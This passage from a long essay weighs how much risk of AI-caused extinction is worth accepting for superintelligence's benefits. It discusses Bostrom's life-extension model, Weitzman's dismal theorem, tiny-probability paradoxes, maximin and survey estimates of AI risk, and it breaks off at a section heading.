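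That estimate comes from studies of how people value ordinary lengths of life. It implies that a person should accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death in return for doubling their remaining years, which few people would do. Anyone who would not accept even a 20 percent chance of death to live 1,400 years must think such a life is less than 1.25 times as good as an ordinary one.

Bostrom disputes the view that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life and gains little from more. He thinks people who hold it confuse age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value the next year of life, but weak evidence of how much they would value their nine-hundredth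 year.

### Would people accept the deal?

In a footnote, Bostrom lets x stand for either the chance that everyone dies or the share of people expected to die. The same arithmetic would therefore favour killing 97 percent of humanity for certain so that the remaining 3 percent could live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find that monstrous. But the original gamble is even worse for anyone who cares at all whether humanity continues, because the 3 percent would be about 240 million people who could carry on civilisation, while a failed launch would probably leave nobody.

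A defender of the model could reply that deliberately killing people is different from running a risk that everyone shares. Even if a lottery chose the victims, so that everyone had the same chance, a few people would end up with everything and the rest would be dead. This reply is somewhat persuasive, partly because the objection has little to do with the figure of 97 percent. At a risk of 1 percent, the equivalent deal would kill about 80 million people, and most of us would reject that too. So either no benefit justifies even a small risk of extinction, or we judge killing and shared risk by different standards.

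Jones's planner also treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Jones notes that many people disagree and that their view could lead to lower cutoffs.

Another objection is that nobody has asked the people whose lives are at stake. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström (2025) concludes that the medical rule of informed consent fits badly here, because giving every person a veto would block almost any large project. He asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In a later essay, he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent and suggests that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before the risk is taken.

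Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers that we put other people at risk without their consent all the time, for example when we drive to work or pass on the flu. Imposing a risk therefore can't be wrong in itself, and the argument has to depend on the size of the risk. This is a good answer to anyone who demands a veto, but it works less well against Häggström's proposal, because legislatures already set the rules for driving, and drivers face the danger they impose on others. It is reasonable to ask for democratic consent when everyone could die.

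Häggström also objects, in *Full speed ahead!*, that Bostrom's model counts only people alive today, and counts their well-being but not most of what they want. Bostrom argues that concern for others roughly cancels out, because old people may want a delay for their grandchildren's sake while young people may want to hurry for their parents' sake. That leaves out the wish that humanity should continue after everyone now alive has died. Many living people have this wish, so a model that fully counted their preferences would have to include it.

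Adding it to the simple model shows how strong it would need to be. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as h extra years of their own life, and that humanity would survive without superintelligence. The launch is then worthwhile when

(1 − x) × (1,400 + h) > 40 + h

If h is 40, so that the person values humanity's future as much as the rest of their own life, the cutoff falls only from 97 to 94 percent. The wish would have to be about 300 times as strong to lower the cutoff to 10 percent. With a 3 percent discount rate, however, valuing the two equally lowers the cutoff from 44 to 28 percent, and a wish six times as strong lowers it to 10 percent. Häggström's objection therefore matters much more when distant years of life count for less than near ones.

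Häggström guesses that most people would not accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000, though he offers no survey. He also worries that politicians will treat Bostrom's model as policy advice, while Bostrom can always say he never intended that. Bostrom writes that the analysis implies no particular policy, and he recommends being ready to pause briefly before full deployment. Both points are fair. The 97 percent figure is correct for a narrow question about life expectancy, but it would be a very bad rule for a government to follow.

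### Existing people or all possible people

Bostrom calls his approach person-affecting because it counts only the interests of people who exist now. An impersonal view, which also counts everyone who might exist in the future, leads to a very different answer. Bostrom also wrote the best-known argument for that answer.

Bostrom (2003) argues in *Astronomical Waste* that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe (extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential) matters far more than speed. He estimates that each second of delay in spreading through our local supercluster of galaxies would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even if they were all biological humans. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction would lose all of it. Cutting the risk by one percentage point would therefore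 be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, which is 1 percent of a billion years.

At the same exchange rate, getting to superintelligence 40 years sooner would justify at most about a 1 in 25 million extra chance of extinction. On the person-affecting view, superintelligence could justify a risk of 97 percent. No plausible revision to the growth forecast would change the acceptable risk nearly as much.

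However, the 97 percent figure comes from comparing building superintelligence with never building it, while the 1 in 25 million figure comes from comparing building it now with building it later. If a halt meant that humanity never spread beyond Earth, then on the impersonal view the halt itself would be an existential catastrophe, and a large risk could be worth accepting to avoid it. The impersonal view therefore supports delaying for as long as safety requires, but not giving up superintelligence altogether.

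The acceptable risk also depends on what would follow a catastrophe. Bostrom defined extinction in terms of intelligent life that originated on Earth, which could include AI systems. If the systems that replaced humanity had good lives of their own, the loss would be smaller on an impersonal view, although everyone alive at the time would still have died. Nobody knows whether such systems would be conscious or would care about anything worthwhile, so this possibility weakens the argument but doesn't settle it.

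Häggström was surprised that someone known for warning about extinction was now arguing for moving fast. But the 2003 paper had already argued that people who count only the living must balance speed against safety, since they want people alive today to survive long enough to benefit. The new paper quantifies that balance. Jones's planner counts future generations but discounts them, so his view falls between counting only the living and giving future generations equal weight.

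### The Faust parameter

Most people with a view on acceptable risk have never used a model to reach it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on AI safety at OpenAI, gave such informal limits a name in February 2023. His essay *Should GPT exist?* defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept in order for everyone to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He confessed that his own might be as high as 2 percent.

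Some readers took this as a forecast. Aaronson explained in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* that it was only the risk he would tolerate, but he then forecast about the same risk, giving a 2 percent chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity, and he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

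Aaronson's 2 percent is close to Jones's cutoffs for γ = 3, but only by coincidence, since Aaronson was weighing the risk against knowledge and Jones was weighing it against consumption. Häggström uses "Faust parameter" more broadly, for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept from continued AI development, and warns against applying it to each new model separately. It only makes sense as a limit on the total risk, because if every release carried a 2 percent risk, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them.

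*Kelly Bets On Civilization*, a reply to Aaronson, makes the same point with a gambling example. A gambler who wins 75 percent of double-or-nothing bets makes money on average, but has a 76 percent chance of being broke after five bets if they stake everything each time. Under the Kelly rule, a formula for how much to stake, the gambler would bet half their money each time. Society can survive losing some bets on most technologies because they put only part of civilisation at stake, but a technology that could kill everyone puts all of it at stake.

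A gambler following the Kelly rule maximises the expected logarithm of wealth and never risks everything, however good the odds, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Jones's planner also has logarithmic utility but accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction, because Jones gives death a value of zero. That is worse than being alive but finite, so a large enough gain can outweigh it.

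## Can a very unlikely catastrophe justify any sacrifice?

A person who maximises expected value will accept any sacrifice to avoid an unlikely catastrophe, as long as the catastrophe is bad enough. In the three-option example, safeguarded development has a 0.25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If catastrophe is worth −L instead of −2,000, safeguarded development is worth

80 × 0.9975 − 0.0025L = 79.8 − 0.0025L

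This reaches zero when L is about 31,900, or 16 times the loss in the base case. Above that, a halt has the higher expected value, even though safeguarded development would turn out well 399 times in 400. A lower probability of catastrophe only raises the loss needed to justify a halt. If the probability were one in a million, a loss of about 80 million points would be enough.

But enormous stakes don't always favour a halt. The example assumes that a halt carries no risk. If it instead left a 0.3 percent chance of the same catastrophe, perhaps because less careful rivals carried on, it would be worth −0.003L, which is worse than safeguarded development however large L becomes. When the loss is large enough, the best option is the one with the lowest total probability of catastrophe, and what it sacrifices hardly matters.

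### Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Real disasters come in many sizes, so the expected loss depends on how quickly their probability falls as the damage grows. For people's heights, probability falls very quickly above the average. The average American man is 5 feet 9 inches tall, and nobody has ever reached 9 feet. Phillips-Robins (2022) points out in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* that share prices behave differently. Between 1871 and 2021, the S&P 500 index of American shares rose by 50.3 percent in its best month and fell by 26.4 percent in its worst. A normal distribution (the bell curve) with the same average and spread would have produced a largest rise of only about 16 percent and a largest fall of about 15 percent. Share prices have what statisticians call fat tails, meaning that extreme events are much more common than a bell curve would suggest.

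The economist Martin Weitzman thought that fat tails could overturn the usual economics of climate change. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he showed that fat tails can arise from ignorance alone and can make the expected loss infinite.

Let C be future consumption as a share of today's, and let γ be the coefficient of risk aversion from Jones's models. The value of an extra future dollar is then proportional to C^(−γ), which rises steeply as people get poorer. If Y is ln C, then C^(−γ) equals e^(−γY). When Y follows a normal distribution whose spread we know, the average of e^(−γY) is finite, because the probability of a very low Y falls faster than the value of a dollar rises.

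But we don't know the spread, so we have to estimate it from n past observations. Disasters are so rare that the true spread could be much larger than those observations suggest. A forecast therefore has to average over all the possible spreads, giving more weight to the ones that fit the data. Averaging normal distributions in this way gives a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same as a normal distribution in the middle but has fat tails, where its probability density falls only as a power of Y, roughly |Y|^(−(n+k)). Here k is the strength of our prior knowledge.

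An exponential eventually outgrows any power. Suppose n + k is 10 and γ is 2. Going from Y = −10 to Y = −20 makes an outcome about 1,000 times less likely (2¹⁰) but an extra dollar 485 million times as valuable (e²⁰). The average value of an extra dollar, known as expected marginal utility, is therefore infinite. With more observations, the exponential takes over further out, but no finite number of observations prevents it from taking over.

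If an extra unit of future consumption has infinite expected value, there is no limit to what people should give up today to secure it. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem and described it as a "generalized precautionary principle". He considered climate change the most worrying danger, but thought the theorem might also apply to perhaps half a dozen others, including pandemics, asteroids and "runaway computer systems".

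### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus accepted the mathematics but doubted that it applies very often. *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (Nordhaus 2009) concluded that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. A longer version, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus 2010), explains that the value of an extra dollar must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero, and that the tail must be very fat.

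Nordhaus illustrates the first condition with an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay however small the chance of a collision, even if it is 1 in 10^1,000,000. He finds this unrealistic because societies tolerate a tiny chance of ruin when preventing it would be extremely expensive.

For the second condition, suppose the chance that consumption falls below a fraction c of its former level is proportional to cᵃ, so that a low value of a means a fat tail. Nordhaus estimated a from falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He got about 4.2 for falls of more than 15 percent and about 2.4, with a much wider margin of error, for falls of more than 70 percent. Taking 3 as a rough middle value, he calculated that γ would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, a higher value than economists normally observe.

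The margin is narrower than that. It takes a γ of 4 to make expected well-being infinitely negative, but Weitzman measured the value of an extra dollar, and the average of c^(−γ) is already infinite when γ equals a. With a at 2.4, a γ of 3, one of the values Jones uses, would be enough. Weitzman's version also has a much fatter tail than any of these, because his power law applies to the logarithm of consumption. In any case, Nordhaus's data come from countries that survived their disasters, with the rest of the world still there to trade with them or send aid, so they are weak evidence about a disaster that might leave no survivors.

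Nordhaus's more damaging objection is that the theorem describes how bad the future might be but includes no policy that could improve it. If nothing can stop the very worst asteroids, they shouldn't affect how much we spend on stopping the others. A government that faced an infinite expected loss from AI would still have to find out whether a pause or a safeguard made catastrophe less likely.

Nordhaus also criticised how Weitzman estimated the tail for climate change. Weitzman averaged the upper limits from 22 studies, added an allowance for feedbacks such as methane from thawing permafrost, and got a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C. Nordhaus objected that this averaging gives a study with ten observations as much weight as one with ten thousand. Combining the evidence properly would make the tail thinner. The same mistake is easy to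 make with AI forecasts, where the most alarming figure may come from the forecaster with the least information.

Weitzman had anticipated part of this reply. He wrote that anyone can remove the infinity by cutting off the tail or limiting the loss, but that the answer is then a very large number that depends on where they set the cutoff or limit. Weitzman (2011) later said he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

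### When the worst outcome is extinction

A consumption level of Y = −10 is about $2 a year for someone who now consumes $40,000. People would die long before they became that poor, so the infinity comes from consumption levels at which nobody would be alive. Weitzman therefore added a floor at which everyone dies. He set it using λ, the value of a life, or of civilisation as a whole, in multiples of a person's consumption. In his formal theorem, the expected value of an extra dollar grows without limit as λ does.

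For any particular λ, however, the sacrifice is limited. With γ = 2, Weitzman's formulas imply that the share of a period's consumption worth giving up to remove a probability q of extinction is

qλ/(1 + qλ)

| Value of civilisation (λ) | To remove a 0.5% risk | To remove a one-in-a-million risk |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 1% |
| 1 billion | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

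Weitzman gives the 83 percent figure himself. A λ of 100 is close to ordinary estimates of the value of one person's life. He thinks the right λ for civilisation is presumably much higher, but he doesn't claim to know it. At a risk of 0.5 percent, raising λ from 100 to 1,000 increases the sacrifice from a third of consumption to most of it. At a risk of one in a million, the sacrifice is small unless λ is enormous.

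In proposing rules for how American agencies should analyse catastrophes, Phillips-Robins argues that extinction sets a lower limit on well-being and that treating it as infinitely bad is implausible. People accept some risk of death in exchange for other things they value. He cites the judge Richard Posner's "minimum estimate" that extinction would cost $600 trillion. On that figure, lowering its probability by one in a million is worth $600 million, and lowering it by one in a billion is worth $600,000. Both amounts are reasonable, and neither would justify giving up a whole technology.

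The limit is much weaker for someone who also counts all possible future people. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* implies that lowering the probability of extinction by one in a billion would be worth delaying humanity's spread through space by about a year. The loss from extinction is still finite, but it is so large that even very small probabilities can dominate the decision.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous values

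Philosophers have found this problem very hard to avoid. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years but works with probability 0.999. The next ticket gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Every trade multiplies the reward by ten and cuts its probability by just 0.1 percent, so every trade looks good. After 50,000 trades, the ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

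Beckstead and Thomas prove that there are only three ways to respond. The first is to be reckless, which means giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one. The second is to be timid, which means refusing at some point to accept a slightly lower probability of a reward, however much better the reward becomes. The third is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

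The same choice arises with losses. Someone who is reckless about losses would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of suffering for vastly longer. A society with this attitude would give up almost everything AI could offer to avoid a one-in-a-trillion chance of a sufficiently terrible outcome.

The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson calls nearly the same attitude fanaticism and defends it. He thinks we should follow expected value even when the probabilities are tiny, because the alternatives are worse. Beckstead and Thomas don't go that far, but they describe some problems with timidity. The simplest way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how valuable things can be. The importance of helping people here then depends on how well life has gone elsewhere. If enough wonderful lives had already existed in distant galaxies, greatly improving the lives of hundreds of millions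 of very poor people would have only trivial value.

Recklessness has serious problems too. Beckstead and Thomas show that, on weak assumptions, a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite benefit. Such a person could ignore an unlikely religious or physical speculation about how to gain eternal life only if they were completely certain it was false.

For extinction, there is a partial way out. A person who counts only the interests of people alive today can stop at some point without being timid. The devil's trades work because the reward can keep growing, but the loss from extinction is limited on this view, since only about 8 billion people are alive and each can die only once. A low enough probability therefore makes it a minor concern.

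### Ignoring tiny probabilities

People who do count the distant future might ignore very small probabilities. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714 that such probabilities should count as zero, and the philosopher Bradley Monton, who defends the idea today, named it Nicolausian discounting. American regulators sometimes do the same, and Phillips-Robins notes that the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to round small, uncertain risks of disaster down to zero in some circumstances.

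The difficulty with ignoring outcomes below a probability threshold is that almost any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50 percent chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and ignoring them all would make the offer worthless. They suggest a better version that ignores only the best and worst extremes of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. But this version still implies, oddly, that saving one life with a probability just above the threshold is better than saving any number of lives with a probability just below it.

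As with Aaronson's Faust parameter, a threshold for AI makes sense only if it applies to the total risk. If regulators ignored any risk below 1 in 50,000, developers could release 10,000 models that each carried a 1 in 100,000 risk, and the total risk would be about 10 percent.

Phillips-Robins prefers to count small probabilities rather than ignore them, but to be more sceptical about where they come from. A claim that a policy will save ten lives may be plausible, but a claim that it will save billions suggests an error in the calculation. As the claimed benefit grows, the probability that the claim is true should fall, perhaps faster than the benefit rises. For instance, if the probability of saving N lives is 1/N², the expected number of lives saved is 1/N, so larger claims deserve less attention. This is a reason to dismiss many fanciful claims, such as a stranger's promise of astronomical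 rewards in return for your wallet, but not a danger for which there is independent evidence.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to Beckstead and Thomas, argues that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, and that people can set it aside in those cases without being irrational. That may be right, but a government that sets it aside still has to decide how much to spend. Phillips-Robins offers the more practical compromise of doing the calculation and also requiring a plausible case in words whenever the result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss.

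### How much future is at stake?

Another response is that the stakes are smaller than they look. The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who put an astronomical value on reducing existential risk often overlook the other risks humanity would face afterwards. Surviving this century is worth much less if a later catastrophe is likely to kill everyone anyway.

A simple version of his argument assumes that humanity faces the same probability of extinction, r, in every century, and that each century it survives is worth v. Anyone who survives this century can expect a total value of v/r, counting this century and all later ones. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving it by f × r. The gain is therefore

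f × r × v/r = f × v

Even removing this century's risk completely would add only one century's worth of value. This is true whether r is 1 percent or 50 percent, because a higher r means there is more risk to remove but also shortens the future we can expect if we survive this century.

The result is very different if later centuries are safer than this one. In the base case of the three-option example, safeguards cut the probability of catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points. That reduction is worth less than four years of civilisation at its present level if the risk of extinction in every later century is 20 percent, 75 years if it is 1 percent, and 7.5 million years if it is one in ten million.

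So the argument from an enormous future depends on humanity being in an unusually dangerous period now and becoming extremely safe afterwards. That could be true, since people living on many planets would be harder to wipe out and advanced AI might help to prevent other disasters. But there is little evidence that the risk would fall as low as one in ten million, and Thorstad is right to ask for some.

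His argument doesn't get rid of fanaticism, however. Someone who gives the very safe future only a 1 percent chance should still value the safeguards at about 75,000 years of civilisation. An unlikely but very long future then dominates the calculation, just as an unlikely catastrophe did before.

### More than one catastrophe

A society that sacrifices everything to prevent one catastrophe has nothing left to prevent the next. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this tradeoff matters well before the sacrifice becomes total. When the costs are large, it can be wrong to assess each danger separately and prevent it if the benefit exceeds the cost, as economists usually recommend.

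In Martin and Pindyck's simplest example, two catastrophes will certainly happen at some future date unless society prevents them, and each would halve consumption. Preventing either one costs 35 percent of consumption, both today and at the later date. They set γ to 2, which makes total well-being equal to minus the sum of 1/consumption in the two periods.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption today | Consumption later | Total well-being |
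|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1 | 0.25 | −5.00 |
| One | 0.65 | 0.325 | −4.62 |
| Both | 0.42 | 0.42 | −4.73 |

Preventing either catastrophe alone is worth 40 percent of consumption and costs 35 percent. But preventing both is worth only 60 percent, not 80, because people who have already given up a lot find it harder to give up more. The best choice is therefore to prevent exactly one.

Greater risk aversion can make the best plan less ambitious. Martin and Pindyck consider a large number of small, identical catastrophes. Preventing each one is worth 2 percent of consumption and costs 1.5 percent. Society should prevent 17 of them if risk aversion (γ) is 2, nine if it is 3 and only six if it is 4. It also isn't always right to start with the most valuable project. In another example, the best plan is to prevent two smaller catastrophes but not the largest one.

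Other dangers can also make preventing a particular one more worthwhile. Without the second catastrophe, preventing the first would be worth only 33 percent of consumption instead of 40, because people would be richer and would miss the lost consumption less. In Thorstad's argument, other dangers make prevention less worthwhile, because a later extinction would destroy whatever we had saved. Whether other dangers strengthen or weaken the case for AI safety therefore depends on whether they would reduce people's consumption or kill them.

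None of this matters much for modest spending like Shulman and Thornley's programme, which would cost less than 0.2 percent of American GDP a year, too little to affect what the country could do about other dangers. It matters a great deal for proposals to give up a large share of what AI could produce, because the same resources could help prevent nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

### Is AI risk a tiny probability?

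Phillips-Robins discusses some scientists' suggestion that a particle accelerator might create a "strangelet", a particle that would collapse the Earth into an extremely dense sphere. The chance was extremely slim, so the argument for banning accelerators depended almost entirely on how bad the result would be.

Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI are usually 1 percent or more. A common figure in surveys of AI researchers is 5 percent. Such numbers are judgements and may be badly wrong, but 5 percent would have to be 5,000 times too high for the true risk to be 1 in 100,000. At 5 percent, precautions can be justified without astronomical stakes. In the three-option example, where a catastrophe means a loss of only 2,000 points, safeguards are better than full speed at any risk above about 1.27 percent.

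A single precaution may still change the total risk by very little. A company that delays one model by a month might lower it by one in a million. Delaying the model is no more fanatical than buying a smoke alarm, which also rarely prevents a death. Many small reductions can add up to a large one, and at Posner's figure of $600 trillion, a one-in-a-million reduction would be worth $600 million. The company needs some evidence that its delay lowers the risk at all, since an effect this small could easily be an increase instead.

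The case for a complete halt depends more on the size of the loss. If the risk at full speed is 5 percent, safeguards reduce it to 1.25 percent, and a halt is better only if the loss exceeds about 6,300 points. If the risk at full speed is 1 percent, the loss has to exceed 31,900. If better safeguards reduced the remaining risk to one in a million, the loss would have to be around 80 million. As AI becomes safer, the argument for giving up the rest of its benefits becomes more like the argument against the particle accelerator.

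## When is it reasonable to plan for the worst case?

Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Unlike every calculation so far, it doesn't need a probability of catastrophe. In the three-option example, full speed and safeguarded development can both end at −2,000, while a halt can't end below zero, so maximin chooses the halt. It would still choose the halt if the probability of catastrophe were one in a trillion, or if success were worth a million points instead of 100.

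This result depends on a halt being perfectly safe. If a halt leaves even a tiny chance of the same catastrophe, all three options have a worst outcome of −2,000, and maximin can't rank them. A common way to break the tie is to compare the second-worst outcomes, which are 100 for full speed, 80 for safeguarded development and 0 for a halt, so full speed wins. A background risk of one in a trillion is enough to switch the choice from a halt to full speed. Safeguarded development wins in neither case, because maximin ignores any reduction in the probability of the worst outcome.

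### Rawls's conditions

The philosopher John Rawls, maximin's most famous defender, used the rule to argue for his principles of justice but never recommended it for every decision. According to *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024), Rawls thought maximin made most sense when three conditions all hold: the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the possible outcomes of the other options.

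In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner turned these conditions into a limited precautionary principle, under which we should take precautions against the worst case when all three hold. In an example of his that Sunstein quotes, option A will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and option B will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, B is the sensible choice, because the extra $50 isn't worth the chance of being shot. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, so that people can't demand precautions against anything they can imagine.

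Gardiner thought that climate change and genetically modified crops both met the conditions. Sunstein says the crops example now looks badly dated, which suggests that people can too easily persuade themselves that the conditions hold. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that Gardiner's principle matches our intuitions, even in the standard environmental cases.

### Are there reliable probabilities?

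In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, according to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026). In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, estimated the chance of extinction by 2100. They spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts considered a less extreme disaster, in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years.

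| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar, no time limit | 5% | 0–70% (middle 90% of answers) |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.25–12% (middle half) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | about 0–1% (middle half) |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 2% | – |
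| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people killed, by 2100 | 10% | – |

Individual researchers disagree even more. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and, in a post viewed more than 110 million times, accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of about 50 percent, with no stated time limit, from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

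At the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun considers one much less likely than a nuclear catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports both views. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, whose own figure is 10 to 20 percent, warning that people who give such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

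AI systems' estimates of the risk vary much less than people's. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question, and their median answer was 10 percent, with the middle 90 percent of answers between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. This similarity is weak evidence about the risk, because Kauk thinks the models are probably averaging what people have written. About 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

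In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton researchers Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue that governments should not base policy on any of these figures. They see only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. The first is to count past events, as insurers do with accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened before. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they combine records of small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the chance of a large one, but there is no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgement, which has to rest on the forecaster's track record.

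A forecaster's track record can't help with rare events. If one forecaster always gives the true probability and another does the same but never goes below 1 percent, the second will overstate a one-in-a-million danger by a factor of 10,000. Yet telling from their scores that the first is better would take roughly a hundred million forecasts, or a trillion under another common scoring method.

Kapoor and Narayanan add that people who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting, which probably pushes risk estimates up. They say that if anyone's estimates deserve weight, it should be the superforecasters'. Later evidence doesn't support that preference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall on 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

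AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the estimates by noting that the survey's organisers asked about extinction or something similar in four different ways, and that three gave a median of 5 percent and the other 10 percent. This shows that the answers don't depend much on the wording, but researchers can be consistently wrong. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024), who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy for rare and unique events. One advantage is that a forecaster who gives a number is easier to hold to account than one who says a disaster "could" happen.

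Kapoor and Narayanan conclude in their essay that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that it is negligible either. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that people who want to restrict others' freedom have to justify it. That is a reasonable view about who bears the burden of proof, but it doesn't make the danger any smaller. Gardiner could accept everything they say about risk estimates, since unreliable probabilities are the first condition for his principle.

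That condition holds only in part. Sunstein distinguishes pure uncertainty, where we can say nothing about a probability, from bounded uncertainty, where we can place it within a range. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20 percent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the sceptics gave 0.12 percent. A range from 0.1 to 10 percent covers most of the medians above. Even a range that wide is information, and strict maximin does not use it.

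### Is there little to gain and a safe minimum?

A permanent halt to AI development fails the second condition. Sunstein writes that eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Jones's ceiling on the value of wealth is a partial defence of the halt, but it doesn't apply to longer lives. Someone with an incurable disease would care a great deal about what AI could add, even if a healthy, wealthy person might not.

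Precautions that sacrifice less come closer to meeting the condition. A company that spends two more weeks testing a model loses very little. But hardly anyone needs maximin to justify a precaution against disaster that sacrifices almost nothing, so a principle limited to such cases risks being trivial, as Sunstein says. Two more weeks of testing also doesn't rule out catastrophe, so the worst case is just as bad with the testing as without it.

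Extinction clearly meets the third condition, that some outcomes are unacceptable. But the precaution must also avoid such outcomes, and a halt to AI might not. If AI progresses rapidly, the median expert on the 2026 panel gives a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10 percent chance of one caused by AI. If progress is slow, the median expert attributes only about 30 percent of the danger to AI, so a halt would leave most of it in place.

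### Harsanyi's objection and Sunstein's answer

Economists such as John Harsanyi argued against Rawls that only someone with an infinite aversion to risk would follow maximin. In the three-option example, the less likely a catastrophe is under safeguarded development, the larger the loss must be to justify a halt. Maximin requires a halt at any probability above zero, so someone who follows it must treat the loss as infinite.

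Sunstein replies that this objection begs the question, because it assumes the chooser knows the probability is small, whereas Rawls was writing about people who don't know it. Milton Friedman and other economists denied that such people exist, arguing that anyone who makes a choice acts as if they had probabilities in mind. Sunstein answers that an observer could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but that this doesn't make those probabilities a sound basis for action.

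But he concedes that the objection can succeed when uncertainty is bounded. If regulators know the chance of disaster is between 0.02 and 0.05 percent, maximin still requires them to eliminate it, almost regardless of what they must give up. This concession matters for AI because even if the range were as wide as 0.1 to 10 percent, success would be much more likely than catastrophe.

Precautions can also create dangers. Strict rules against genetically modified crops might have deprived very poor people of cheap nutrition. A halt to AI might prevent the discovery of a treatment that would have stopped a pandemic, or leave the technology to the least careful developers. If nobody can assign probabilities to those dangers either, catastrophe is possible with or without the precaution, and maximin gives no guidance.

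Sunstein asks how much worse the worst case is and what we would lose by avoiding it. Suppose a new technology could bring benefits of $2 billion a year or, at worst, a loss of $10 million. Maximin would require a ban, but a country that can easily absorb a $10 million loss should allow the technology. A ban makes much more sense when the worst case threatens lives and the gain is modest.

Comparing possible losses works well when one is much larger than the other, but it relies on probabilities more than it appears to. In the three-option example, a halt gives up at most 100 points to avoid a loss of 2,000. Halting is better than full speed only if the probability of catastrophe is above 4.8 percent, so anyone persuaded to halt by the 20-to-1 ratio alone has in effect assumed a probability at least that high.

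Sunstein concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable when genuine catastrophe is possible and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. If we take too many precautions, he writes, "so be it". Excessive precaution is easier to accept when it means a slightly taller sea wall than when it means losing a technology that could save many lives.

### Two milder rules

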